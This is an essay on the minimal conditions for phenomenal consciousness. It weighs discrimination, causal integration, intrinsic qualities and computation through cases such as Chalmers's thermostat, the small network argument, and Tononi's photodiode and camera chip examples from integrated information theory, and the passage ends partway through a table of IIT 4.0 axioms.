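# The Least That Consciousness Requires: Qualities, Binding and Computation

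## The question and the four proposed conditions

Phenomenal consciousness, or experience, is the felt side of mental life, such as the redness in seeing red or the ache of a sore shoulder. Most people think other people and dogs have it, and hardly anyone thinks a heap of sand does. People disagree about wasps, single cells, thermostats and computers because nobody has established what a physical system must have to feel anything. The question is what minimum would be enough.

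The usual definition of consciousness comes from Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which held that a creature is conscious exactly when there is something it is like to be that creature. The phrase refers to how things are for the creature itself, not to what they resemble. A zoologist can work out how a bat uses the echoes of its shrieks to judge a moth's distance and shape, and still have no idea how any of this feels to the bat. The way an experience feels is its quality, or quale (plural qualia).

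The word "consciousness" is also used for several other things. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, follow the philosopher Ned Block in calling a state access-conscious when its content is available for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. Phenomenal consciousness instead concerns how the state feels. In people the two nearly always occur together, but Nagel thought that animals without language have experiences about which they hold no beliefs. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, add the case of complete locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious patient is too paralysed to give any outward sign of consciousness. Self-awareness is different again, because a system might model itself as distinct from the world and one could still wonder whether having the model feels like anything.

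Experience is also different from intelligence. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) observe in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2. Presumably, it feels nothing. Chandaria and colleagues see no logical reason for intelligence and experience to go together, though they suspect that designs that produce one may tend to produce the other.

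The hard problem, as David Chalmers named it, is to explain why any physical process comes with experience. Explaining how a brain sorts wavelengths of light and produces the word "red" explains a set of functions but leaves open why performing them feels like something. The question of what consciousness requires at minimum is narrower. Chandaria and colleagues separate the hard problem from the mapping problem, which is to find out which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. They argue that one can work on the mapping problem without settling what experience ultimately is. That seems right for most of the proposals below, but less clearly so for intrinsic qualities, since anyone who makes those a condition has already taken a position on what experience is.

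### Four candidates

The least demanding candidate is discrimination, the capacity to tell states of the world apart by going into different internal states. In an example from Chandaria and colleagues, seeing a black draughts piece rather than a white one settles a single yes-or-no question and so conveys one bit of information. An experience that differed in no way from any other its owner might have would hardly be an experience of anything. But discrimination may occur without experience. In masking experiments, a second image follows a briefly shown word or shape so closely that viewers do not see the first one. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) reviews evidence that the brain can still process a masked word's meaning, and so tell it from other words, even though viewers report no experience of it.

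Discrimination can occur in parts that do not affect one another. Causal integration requires that the parts do affect one another, so that nobody could cut the system in two without loss. A heap of sand fails this requirement because, unlike the parts of a brain, its grains carry on much as before when the whole is split in two. Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, takes this idea furthest by identifying experience with an irreducible structure of causes and effects. The idea is appealing because we do not experience a visual scene as a list of separate patches. But integration is a physical property, and it takes a further argument to show that a physically undivided system has an undivided experience, or any experience.

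Other philosophers think that connections between states are not enough for consciousness unless the states have intrinsic qualities. An intrinsic quality is one that a state has in itself, regardless of its effects or its relations to other states. On a view that goes back to Bertrand Russell, physics describes matter only by its relations and dispositions. It describes an electron's charge, for instance, by how the electron pushes and pulls on other things. The electron may also have a nature of its own, and felt qualities may belong to that nature. The proposed condition is therefore that a conscious system needs intrinsically qualitative states and that these states must join into one whole, because a million separate specks of feeling would not amount to somebody looking at a landscape. How they could join is known as the combination problem. Illusionists such as Keith Frankish reply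 that intrinsic qualities do not exist and that people misdescribe their own brain processes when they look inward. If they are right, this condition requires something that no human being has. The question of what consciousness minimally requires would still survive in an altered form because, as Chandaria and colleagues point out, illusionists distinguish processing that comes with an impression of experience from processing that does not.

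Computation is the remaining candidate. Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the material. Chandaria and colleagues think it is probably the dominant view among computer scientists. The view requires no intrinsic qualities, and it requires causal integration only to the extent that the computation itself involves it.

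### What a computation is

A computation is a series of state changes that follow a formal rule, described without regard to what the states are made of. For example, a machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s needs only two states, A and B. It starts in A.

| State now | Input | Next state | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | A | off |
| A | 1 | B | on |
| B | 0 | B | on |
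| B | 1 | A | off |

Given the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine goes to B, stays in B, returns to A and ends in B with the lamp on, because it has received an odd number of 1s. The four lines of the table are the entire computation, and they contain nothing about voltage, weight or size. An engineer could build the machine as a circuit that holds either a high or a low voltage, and a carpenter could build it as a wooden flap that each marble tips to the other side. Either object implements the computation, meaning that it really carries it out, provided that its physical conditions follow one another as the table requires. (What counts as "really" carrying out a computation is disputed, most sharply in the case of a rock.) The material matters only if it stops the object from following the table, as when the flap sticks. A flap that works implements the computation as well as a transistor does.

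State A is defined only by its place in this table, as the state that a 0 leaves unchanged and a 1 turns into B. Functionalists define mental states in the same way. For them, pain is whatever state injury causes and that in turn leads to wincing and a wish for relief, much as a heart is whatever pumps the blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. Different creatures could then be in pain through quite different physical states, which philosophers call multiple realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism notes that even non-physical states could logically play this role.

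Functionalism as such does not say that the roles are computational. A biological functionalist might insist that nothing counts as pain unless it acts on hormones and sets off survival instincts, and no table of symbols does that. The computational version needs more, and Chandaria and colleagues list three claims on which it rests:

- The brain's relevant workings are computable in principle.
- Hardware that someone could physically build is able to run the simulation.
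- The simulation preserves whatever organisation mental states depend on.

The last of these matters most philosophically. Someone who ties experience to causal integration or to intrinsic qualities can accept that a computer might reproduce every output of a brain and still deny that it reproduces what experience depends on.

### Three things called binding

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "binding", which covers two psychological phenomena and a physical one.

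Feature binding is the joining of separately processed features into one perceived object. Different parts of the visual system may handle colour and shape, yet people looking at a red square and a blue circle do not report a blue square and a red circle. Bayne and Chalmers call the result objectual unity, meaning that the viewer experiences redness and squareness as belonging to a single thing. They say this raises two problems. The first is an engineering problem about how the brain combines information about colour and shape so that both can guide behaviour. The second is why anyone experiences the combined information at all, which a complete solution to the engineering problem might not explain.

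Phenomenal unity, also called phenomenal binding, means that several qualities are felt together in one experience. Bayne and Chalmers define two experiences as phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have both at once, and what it is like to have both includes what it is like to have each. This differs from feature binding, because experiences can be felt together without being bound to one object. In Bayne and Chalmers's example, a man sees a car and hears its engine, but odd acoustics make the noise seem to come from behind him. Nothing in his experience ties the noise to the car, so the sight and the sound lack objectual unity, but there can still be something it is like to see the car while hearing the noise.

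Feature binding also seems to happen without any experience of the result. Doerig and colleagues note that elements hidden by masking can still be fully processed as objects.

Bayne and Chalmers argue against defining phenomenal unity by what a person can report or use all at once. They cite an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second, and a tone afterwards told viewers which row to report. Viewers got an average of 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row the tone picked out, but only 4.5 of the twelve when asked for the whole display. It appears that each row was available but that the rows were not available jointly. Yet there was presumably something it was like to see the whole display, whether it looked like twelve crisp letters or mostly like a blur. Bayne and Chalmers acknowledge that the data can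 be read in other ways (the act of reporting may itself destroy the memory), but their argument requires only that a mind could work this way, which is hard to deny.

Causal integration is part of the physical description of a system, and someone could in principle establish it without mentioning experience. Its relation to phenomenal unity is therefore an open question. Herzog and colleagues imagine two networks of three neurons each and suppose that each network has its own faint consciousness. If the networks are then connected, they might form one consciousness, the original two might continue side by side, or new groupings of neurons might each become conscious. The wiring diagram shows that the six neurons now affect one another, but not which of these outcomes has occurred.

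### Necessary, sufficient and least

A condition is necessary for consciousness if there is no experience without it, and sufficient if there is experience whenever it is present. Being a healthy, awake human is sufficient but not necessary, since bats are conscious too. Recurrent connections, which carry signals back to where they came from, may be necessary but not sufficient. Herzog and colleagues argue that human brains need them because awareness of a stimulus seems to take several hundred milliseconds to arise, and single neurons cannot hold a signal for that long. But two neurons connected to each other form a loop, and few people would call the pair conscious.

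Necessary and sufficient conditions have different uses. Wiese points out in *Minimal models of consciousness* that a merely necessary condition lets us rule systems out, while a condition that is sufficient but not necessary can at best serve as a marker that experience is present. Doerig and colleagues want a theory's mechanism to be both necessary and sufficient. "The least" that consciousness requires is, strictly, what Herzog and colleagues call a minimal sufficient condition, a set of ingredients that is enough for experience but would not be if any were removed. The four candidates need not be rivals, then, since the right set might contain two or three of them. If experience can arise in different ways, there might also be more than one such set, and an ingredient indispensable to one could be absent from another.

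### Why the argument runs through cases

*Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness* (2026) argues that outside observation can rarely verify whether a system is experiencing anything, so a theory that addresses only that question is unlikely to be testable. In humans, researchers work around this by comparing trials in which people report seeing a stimulus with trials in which they do not, and looking for what changed in the brain. This method depends on reports, so it cannot be applied to a light sensor or a crystal. Even for humans, it has not settled which theory is correct, and Doerig and colleagues count dozens of very different ones.

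The remaining task is to work out what each theory implies about systems simple enough to understand completely. Herzog and colleagues turned this into a general challenge, the small network argument. For each model they considered, one can describe a tiny network that meets its requirements but that nobody would want to call conscious. If synchronised firing is sufficient, three interconnected neurons firing in step would qualify. A model in which competition between neurons settles into a stable resonance needs about seven. Nine are enough for a measure of complexity that Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998. Requiring more neurons does not solve the problem, because ten billion in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three.

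A theorist can answer by adding another requirement, or by accepting that the tiny network is very slightly conscious. The second answer is hard to refute because the verdict that the network feels nothing is an intuition that nobody has tested by measurement. Nagel observed that people gradually lose their faith that there is experience as they go down from mammals to flounders and wasps, but their confidence may be a poor guide to whether wasps have experience. A case carries more weight when it shows that a theory conflicts with its own motivation, or that a single device can meet one proposed condition without meeting another.

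The thermostat tests whether discrimination could be enough for consciousness by itself. The photodiode and the camera chip test whether vastly more discrimination helps when the parts stay separate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's matrix multiplier tests whether causal integration suffices in a device that does nothing but arithmetic, and the grid of logic gates tests whether a defender of integration can accept the consequences of saying that it does. People whose experience is less bound test whether experience needs binding, and which kind. Particles with experiences of their own test whether intrinsic qualities could exist without belonging to a larger whole. The brain rebuilt from chips tests whether experience would survive a change of material that left the computation alone. The CPU register tests whether bits that a processor handles together are joined in any sense that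 matters to experience. Two machines that compute the same function test whether the same function is enough when the causal structure differs. The rock that is said to run every program tests whether carrying out a computation is a definite enough fact about a physical object to be a condition of anything.

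## The thermostat

A thermostat switches a heater or cooler on and off according to room temperature. It is about the simplest device that discriminates between states of the world and responds to the difference, so if discrimination is enough for experience, a thermostat has experience. David Chalmers gave the best-known defence of this possibility in a commentary on another philosopher's proposal and again in a book.

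### From NETtalk to the thermostat

The other philosopher was Dan Lloyd, who had proposed that a small artificial neural network could serve as a model of consciousness. His example was NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. Each of its simple units combines the signals it receives and passes on a result. Lloyd emphasized two features of the network. The first, which he called the coincidence condition, was that the distinctions it captures between speech sounds are also distinctions in the human world. The second was superposition, in which the same units carry several pieces of information at once, much as a single look at a Tudor cottage takes in many aspects of it.

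Chalmers replied, in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, that anyone who has gone as far as NETtalk has no good reason to stop there. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output, and the distinction it captures, between hot and cold, is an important one for people. His argument that this might be enough for experience runs roughly as follows:

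1. Experience does not require the ability to report it. Dogs and cats presumably have experiences, and they cannot report them.
2. Experience does not require introspection. People experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about the experience, and a dog may see without having the concepts to think about its own seeing.
3. Experience does not require complexity as such. Complexity matters to life because adaptation and reproduction depend on it. If it matters to experience, it must likewise make some further function possible, and that function is hard to pin down.
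4. What seems most essential in a process such as colour vision is that it makes discriminations and makes the results available to the whole system for controlling behaviour.
5. A thermostat does this.
6. So a thermostat may have experience.

Chalmers states the conclusion cautiously, saying that it begins to seem "just possible". He also considers whether Lloyd's superposition might be the missing requirement, since a thermostat has none. He argues that it is not, using the example of a traumatised creature that has lost its sensitivity to everything except hot and cold. The creature would still feel something, so an experience need not contain many things at once.

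The example is persuasive about what an experience must contain, but it shows very little about the machinery that produces it. Wiese notes that the "simplest" experience can mean either the one with the simplest content or the one that arises from the least that suffices for any experience. Chalmers's creature is simple only in its content. As far as the example shows, it could need an entire brain to feel cold, and most readers probably imagine it with one.

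### Information with two aspects

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) turned the suggestion into a more exact proposal about information. An information space, in his sense, is a set of possible states in which only the differences between the states matter. A physical object realises such a space when differences in the object affect something further along a causal pathway. His example is a light switch, which can sit in infinitely many positions but has only two states that differ in their effect on the light, because the light is on until the switch is about a third of the way down and off after that.

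Experiences also form information spaces. Colours, for example, resemble and differ from one another along three dimensions. The visual system must have states that differ along the same three dimensions, since people can match colours and describe one as darker than another. Chalmers generalises from such cases to what he calls the double-aspect principle, which has two parts:

- Every experience realises an information state that the brain also realises physically.
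- For at least some of the information spaces that physical systems realise, an experience accompanies each physical state.

Chalmers supports the principle with an argument about why people talk of qualities. When someone sees a tomato, the parts of the brain that produce speech have access only to a position in colour space, not to the wavelength of the light or the firing of particular neurons. A system in this situation could tell red from green but could not say how they differ, except in "quality". Information would therefore explain why a brain produces judgments about indescribable qualities, whether or not it has such qualities. Chalmers thinks it natural that whatever explains the judgments should also underlie the experiences. He does not claim to have proved this, and he says the chapter's ideas are the most likely in the book to be entirely wrong.

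The principle leaves open which physical information comes with experience. On the unrestricted version, all of it does, which makes the thermostat an almost minimal case. Chalmers gives it three information states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action. A choice among three states carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. Each state would have a corresponding experience, simply different from the other two. He compares these experiences to a visual field that is entirely black, entirely white or entirely grey, but adds that this makes them sound too complex, because a visual field has spatial dimensions and even grey has a rich character. People could imagine these experiences no better than a blind person can imagine sight.

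The thermostat would have no thoughts, concepts, intelligence or sense of itself. Chalmers suggests picturing an unarticulated flash of experience with nothing around it, and he thinks much of the resistance to the idea comes from imagining something richer. He prefers to say that experiences are associated with the thermostat rather than that the thermostat has them, just as we say that a person, not a brain, has experiences.

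Chalmers tries to make this more believable by moving down the scale from people to mice, fish, slugs and small networks. A mouse makes many perceptual distinctions, and it is natural to suppose that its experience varies with them. If experience stopped somewhere below the mouse, it would either vanish abruptly in an animal that still perceived a good deal, or fade faster than perception did and leave some animals with much less experience than their perceptual abilities would suggest. He finds neither option attractive, and he also thinks it odd that a system of *n* elements should feel nothing while one of *n* + 1 elements felt something. The word "bald" is vague, so no exact number of hairs has to mark where baldness begins, but it is harder to believe that whether a system is conscious could be vague in the same way.

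This counts against a threshold set by the number of parts, but much less against one set by how the parts are organised. Two neurons form a loop only if each signals to the other, so the line between having a loop and not having one is not arbitrary, though nobody has shown that experience begins there. Chalmers himself also allows that simple systems might have only what he calls protophenomenal properties, which are not experiences but make up experiences when combined in the right way. A thermostat would then feel nothing in the usual sense, and experience could still arise gradually.

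### What the argument leaves open

Chalmers does not think any of this solves the hard problem. In his commentary on Lloyd, he grants that network models may explain how a system distinguishes things and uses the distinctions in its behaviour. A model with more units would explain more abilities, but it would not solve the problem. The thermostat's simplicity only makes the problem easier to see. The double-aspect principle is a proposed law of nature that links information to experience, but it does not say why the link should hold, so it does not solve the problem either.

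A certain kind of complexity could be exactly what a system needs to be conscious, even if nobody could explain why. Chalmers accepts something close to this. He uses a thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips to argue that any system with the same functional organisation as a human brain would have the same experiences. So his view that complexity does not explain experience does not support the idea that a thermostat has any.

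More basically, the numbered argument may have missed a requirement. Its first three premises rule out three candidates, and the fourth describes what remains without them, but this does not rule out other requirements. Similarly, showing that sugar, salt and butter do not make dough rise does not show that flour and water are enough. Chalmers writes in *The Conscious Mind* that he can see no ingredient that a mouse has, a thermostat lacks and experience obviously requires. That is a fair answer to someone who calls the idea of a conscious thermostat crazy without saying why. It gives us a reason to be less sure that thermostats feel nothing, which is all Chalmers claims, but it does not show that discrimination is sufficient for experience.

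Masking experiments also provide evidence that discrimination can guide behaviour without experience. Doerig and colleagues describe one in which viewers had to say which way an arrow pointed. This arrow masked a briefer one shown just before it, yet viewers responded faster when the two pointed the same way than when they pointed in opposite directions. Their brains had therefore distinguished left from right in the masked arrow.

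Chalmers has two possible replies to cases like this. The first is that his fourth premise requires the result to be available to the whole system, and the direction of the hidden arrow was not available for report or deliberate choice. This is plausible for human beings, but it makes the thermostat a strange example. A thermostat consists of a sensor and a switch, with no wider system that could receive the result or miss it, so it meets the requirement only because it has so few parts. The second reply, which he makes about unconscious processing in general, is that if all information comes with experience, the processing may involve an experience that belongs to part of the brain and not to the person. No report could refute this, but accepting it means giving up the ordinary evidence about when people are conscious of something. Chalmers also admits that he finds a proliferation of experiences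 within one brain harder to accept than a thermostat with experiences.

### Whose information?

The philosopher John Searle (1997) objected to the whole idea in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's book. He argued that brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, and that anything else that causes it must have causal powers at least equal to the minimum that brains need. The thermostat on his wall, he said, does not have enough structure to be a candidate. He added that "thermostat" does not name a type of physical object. His own used a strip of two metals, but others use expanding mercury, and a person could do the job by watching a thermometer and working the furnace by hand.

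In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Chalmers (1997) replied that the point about causal powers is true but trivial, because the powers in question are just whatever powers produce consciousness. He also replied that whether a thermostat has enough structure is the question in dispute, and that if anyone knew what structure consciousness needs, the problem would be half solved. Both replies seem right. Searle can point out that brains are the only systems we know to be conscious, which is a reason to doubt that thermostats are conscious but doesn't show what they lack. Searle's observation about the variety of thermostats won't persuade a functionalist, who thinks that sameness of material is irrelevant.

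The two also disagreed about what Chalmers had claimed. Searle took him to be committed to panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind, but Chalmers said he was agnostic. Searle found this astonishing in someone who had written that "thermostats are really no different from brains here". In the book, Chalmers was making the narrower point that complete knowledge of the processing in a thermostat or a brain gives us no reason to mention consciousness. In a longer response on his website, he pointed out that the double-aspect principle covers only "at least some" information and that he had also explored a restricted version. The text supports him on panpsychism but less well on thermostats, since he also wrote that he intuitively thought they might qualify even if the principle needs a restriction.

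Searle's most important objection, made in his reply to the letter, was that information exists only relative to observers. He argued that the rings in a tree are information about its age only to someone who can interpret them, and that something is a thermostat only to someone who can use it or interpret it as one. Without observers, everything contains information and the notion becomes empty.

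The neuroscientist Romain Brette makes a similar objection in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, although he rejects Searle's appeal to how absurd the idea sounds. If someone replaced the temperature sensor with a different kind of sensor, or with a random number generator, the rest of the thermostat would work in the same way. Only an outsider can connect its states with temperature, so the thermostat cannot be conscious of temperature. Brette adds that an ordinary thermostat could not even discover that there is anything to be conscious of. Its action always matches its signal, so from the inside there would be a single thing that switches back and forth. If it could choose when to heat and remember what followed, it might notice that the signal changes after a delay, and that the signal takes longer to change back after longer heating. These regularities would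 amount to a primitive concept of temperature.

Chalmers has a good answer to the swapped sensor. The information in his principle is not about anything. He defines each information state of the thermostat by its effect on the heater and the cooler, and replacing the sensor does not change this effect. The thermostat would then have the same three experiences as before, and none of them would be an experience of temperature. One of Brette's readers made much the same point in a comment on his post, noting that an electric current in the visual cortex makes a person see a flash although there is no light. But the answer creates a problem for the commentary on Lloyd, where Chalmers described the thermostat as representing temperature and capturing the difference between hot and cold. If the states are not about temperature, the comparison with a creature that feels hot and cold no longer fits,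 and all that remains is that the three experiences differ from one another.

Chalmers answers the charge of emptiness by comparing information to mass. Everything has mass, but the notion isn't empty, because things have different amounts of it and those amounts explain what they do. Likewise, everything realises some information, but which information a system realises is an objective fact about its causes and effects. He defends this objectivity with a detailed account of what it takes to carry out a computation, an account that matters most in the case of the rock.

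Even if he is right, a thermostat realises too many information spaces. Its metal strip has three relevant states if we follow the pathway to the heater and the cooler. But the strip also bends by continuous amounts and pushes the air aside, and that pathway defines a different space with far more states. Chalmers acknowledges in *The Conscious Mind* that we can nearly always find many slightly different spaces by choosing slightly different pathways or effects. He says that a thermostat has a "canonical" space because we pick it out as an information-processing system. But that seems to make the choice of space depend on an observer again. The three-state description is special because people built the device to control a room's temperature, and it is hard to see why their purpose should decide what the thermostat feels. A law of nature would need some other way to select the right space.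 Chalmers suggests that perhaps only information that the system amplifies counts, or only certain kinds of causation, but he does not settle on either.

One kind he considers is active causation. A thermostat spends most of its time in a single state, and he does not know whether it could have an experience while nothing in it changes. Brette is sure that it could not. In the television series *Bewitched*, a woman freezes everyone around her, and they notice nothing when she releases them. Brette concludes that they experienced nothing while frozen. But frozen people could not form memories either, so they would notice nothing afterwards even if they had experienced something. If Brette is nevertheless right, a thermostat could have at most a brief experience each time it switches.

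### Networks of a few neurons

Herzog and colleagues use the thermostat for the opposite purpose. In their small network argument, they treat it as a network of two neurons, one that senses the temperature and one that controls the heater. Some theorists hold that perception consists of a loop between sensing and acting. If such a loop were sufficient for consciousness, this two-neuron network would be conscious.

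Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, who defend a theory of this kind, also require attention and planning. A driver may steer automatically for miles and become conscious of a road sign only when she has to think about the route. Herzog and colleagues answer that a modeller can add attention to a small network as one input from a second group of neurons, which may also be very small. Requiring rich behaviour would not reliably exclude small networks either, since three suitably connected neurons can settle into a fixed state, oscillate or behave chaotically.

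Their most elaborate example is the nine-neuron network that satisfies Tononi and Edelman's complexity measure. The measure looks for a cluster of neurons that has only loose connections to the rest of the network and a large repertoire of internal states. Herzog and colleagues divide the nine neurons into three groups of three and make the connections between groups as weak as they like. This takes care of the looseness. To get a large repertoire, they let each neuron have 2^*p* possible states, which *p* binary digits describe. The three neurons in a group then agree on a shared state by taking a majority vote on one digit at a time. With three digits and neurons that begin in states 101, 100 and 011, the vote goes like this:

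| Digit | Time allowed | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 ms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 50 ms | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 25 ms | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The group settles on 101 after 175 milliseconds. Each vote takes half as long as the one before, so the total for *p* digits is 200 × (1 − 1/2^*p*) milliseconds. The network can therefore have as large a repertoire as anyone wants with only nine neurons, and still finish in under 200 milliseconds.

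A defender of complexity could object that this network is small only in its number of neurons. With ten digits, each neuron has 1,024 states, and the last vote must finish in about 0.2 milliseconds, less than the duration of a nerve impulse. No real neuron works like this, and a system made of such parts is not obviously simple. The objection somewhat weakens the intuition that the network feels nothing. But Herzog and colleagues offer the network as a formal model that satisfies the measure as stated, so anyone who wants to exclude it has to change the measure.

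Not every theory that they discuss claims to give a sufficient condition for consciousness. They note that Stephen Grossberg, who proposed that all conscious states are resonant states of the brain, explicitly did not claim that all resonant states are conscious. A tiny resonant network without consciousness would therefore not be a counterexample to his view. Doerig and colleagues describe a six-neuron network that explains binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the viewer's experience alternates between the two. They say that it is a model of rivalry, not of consciousness. The small network argument applies only to people who claim that a mechanism is enough for experience wherever it occurs. J. G. Taylor, a neural-network researcher whose own theory was among the targets, called the result disturbing in a commentary quoted in the blog post *The Small Network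 Argument* (2009). He put the threshold for suspicion at networks of about 10 to 100 neurons.

According to Herzog and colleagues, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme accepts that very small networks are faintly conscious. Chalmers considers a similar view of the thermostat. He and Herzog's group both start from the observation that simple devices meet the proposed requirements for consciousness. Chalmers takes this as a reason to consider that such devices might have experience, while Herzog and colleagues conclude that the requirements are incomplete. The observation does not favour either reading, but the second is the better working assumption because it sends researchers to look for a further ingredient. Herzog and colleagues expect science to find one, and suggest that it may lie in a particular kind of connectivity. If so, a thermostat is a poor place to look for it, because it has only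 a sensor and a switch to connect.

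## The photodiode and the camera chip

If telling states apart is not enough for experience, we can look for what else is needed by comparing a person with a device that makes the same distinction. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) did this with a photodiode and a camera chip. He concluded that a conscious system needs a great deal of information and that its parts must affect one another. Integrated information theory (IIT) began as an attempt to measure both at once.

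### Ruling out alternatives

In a thought experiment, a person faces a blank screen and says "light" when it turns on and "dark" when it turns off. A photodiode, a simple light-sensitive component, faces the same screen and sets off a beep when the screen is on. Both distinguish light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything.

Tononi's explanation is that you rule out far more than the photodiode does. Information, in the usual technical sense, is a reduction of uncertainty, and it grows with the number of equally likely alternatives an outcome excludes. The photodiode has only two states, so it excludes one alternative and generates 1 bit. But you could have seen any frame of any possible film, and each would have put you in a different state. So when you see plain light, you rule out darkness and an immense number of other sights, whether or not you think of them.

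On this account, an experience depends on the states the brain could have entered as well as the one it is in. Tononi illustrates this with a person who sees nothing but blue. Suppose we remove the inactive elements of her brain one by one and leave the active, blue-selective neurons intact. Without the elements for red, blue would look like some less differentiated colour. Once the elements for shapes, sounds and thoughts were gone too, the remaining neurons might still distinguish blue from other colours, but only as a photodiode does, and hardly any experience would be left.

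This complicates Chalmers's example of a traumatised creature that feels only hot and cold. Tononi would expect the creature to remain fully conscious if the trauma left the rest of its brain idle but able to respond, but to have almost no experience if the trauma destroyed the rest.

Tononi concludes that a brain in which no neuron fired, but every neuron could still respond, would be conscious ("perhaps that nothing was going on"). If electrodes instead made every neuron fire exactly as yours do, but the connections between them were blocked, the brain would be unconscious. Anyone who identifies experience with a pattern of activity would expect the opposite in both cases. Experiments by a consortium called INTREPID may bear on this. According to Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, the consortium is trying to find out whether disabling neurons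 affects experience differently from leaving them inactive.

*The Problem with Phi* (2015) uses the term "information exclusion" for the idea that what is absent from an experience matters so much to it, and objects that only Tononi's intuition supports this idea. This is a fair objection to the photodiode comparison. You also differ from a photodiode in having memories, a body and neurons that signal back to one another. The comparison gives no reason to single out the number of alternatives over these other differences, so it suggests a hypothesis but doesn't support it much.

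### A million photodiodes

Tononi did not think that information alone was enough for consciousness. He imagined an idealised digital camera with a sensor chip of one million photodiodes, each either on or off. The chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states, or 1,000,000 bits, and would enter a different state for every frame of every film. Yet he wrote that nobody would believe the camera is conscious. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008) repeats the example but says, slightly more mildly, that few people would argue that the camera is conscious.

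The chip lacks causal integration. None of its photodiodes affects any other, so you could cut it into a million pieces and the camera would work exactly as before. The chip has an enormous range of states only to an outside observer who considers all the photodiodes together. In itself, it is a million devices with two states each. Cutting the connections in a brain, by contrast, has disastrous effects. Tononi thinks experience is similarly integrated, since nobody can see the left half of a scene independently of the right half.

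The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* stresses that the theory requires physical integration, not just functional integration. A photographer uses a million dots as one picture, but that does not make any dot affect another. The requirement gives Tononi a partial answer to Searle's objection that information exists only relative to observers, because whether one part of a system affects another does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

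The camera is better evidence than the photodiode because, like a person, it has a huge number of possible states, the feature that was supposed to matter, and most people still think it feels nothing. Someone who believes that thermostats are conscious might say that the chip has a million faint experiences. But even this person has no reason to think that anything in the camera sees the whole picture, so the example still suggests that integration is necessary for a single experience of a scene. It does not suggest that integration is sufficient, because an engineer could wire the photodiodes together so that any cut would change how the chip works, and this might only make the pictures blurry.

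### What a cut destroys

To measure integration, Tononi divides a system into two parts, A and B, and asks how much difference A can make to B. He replaces A's output with random noise, so that every possible output is equally likely, and then works out how much B's response depends on it. The result is the effective information from A to B:

EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

H is entropy, the average information in bits. H(A) is the entropy of the noise, H(B) is the entropy of B's responses, and H(AB) is the entropy of the two together. Because B does not affect the noise, any information that A and B share must come from A's effect on B. Tononi then repeats the calculation in the other direction, from B to A, and adds the two results.

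Two pairs of binary units illustrate this. In the first pair, each unit copies the other's last state. In the second, each unit copies its own last state, and we suppose B is equally likely to start in either state.

| Pair | H(A) | H(B) | H(AB) | EI(A→B) | EI(B→A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Each copies itself | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

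When the units copy each other, A's state determines B's next state, so only two combinations of those states can occur and the joint entropy is 1 bit. When each unit copies itself, as in a camera chip with two photodiodes, all four combinations are equally likely, the joint entropy is 2 bits, and the subtraction leaves a score of 0. A measure that only counted states would give both pairs the same score, because each has four possible states.

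A larger system can be split in two in many ways, and it is only as integrated as its weakest link. Tononi therefore considers every such split and looks for the one with the least effective information. Lopsided cuts automatically score low, however. With eight binary units, a cut that separates one unit from the other seven can carry at most 1 bit each way, while a cut into two groups of four can carry up to 4 bits each way. To correct for this, he divides the effective information across each cut by the maximum entropy of whichever part has the lower maximum. The cut with the lowest ratio is the weakest link, and Φ, in this first version of the theory, is the effective information across that cut before it is divided by the maximum entropy.

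In Tononi's simulations, Φ was highest, at 74 bits, when the elements were connected differently from one another but could all still reach one another. It was considerably lower when all the elements had similar connections or when the network was broken into small clusters. A network of three tightly connected modules, with eight elements each, contained three separate systems with a Φ of 20 bits apiece rather than one large system.

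Tononi calls such a system a complex, which he defined in 2004 as a set of two or more elements that has Φ above zero and is not part of a larger set with higher Φ. In his theory, complexes are the "subjects" of experience, and an element can send signals to a complex without contributing to its experience.

### The current version of the theory

Tononi and his collaborators have revised IIT several times. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from axioms, which are properties they think every conceivable experience has. They then translate each axiom into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience.

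| Axiom | Claim about experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is experience. | Its units must affect things and react to things. |
| Intrinsicality | Experience exists for itself. | The system must have causes and effects within itself. |
| Information | Experience is specific. | The system must pick out one particular cause state and effect state. |
| Integration | Experience is a whole that does not reduce to separate experiences. | The system must do this as a whole that does not reduce to separate parts. |
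| Exclusion | Experience is this whole, with no more and no less in it. | One definite set of units must do this. |
| Composition | Experience has a structure of distinctions and relations. | Subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own, which may overlap. |

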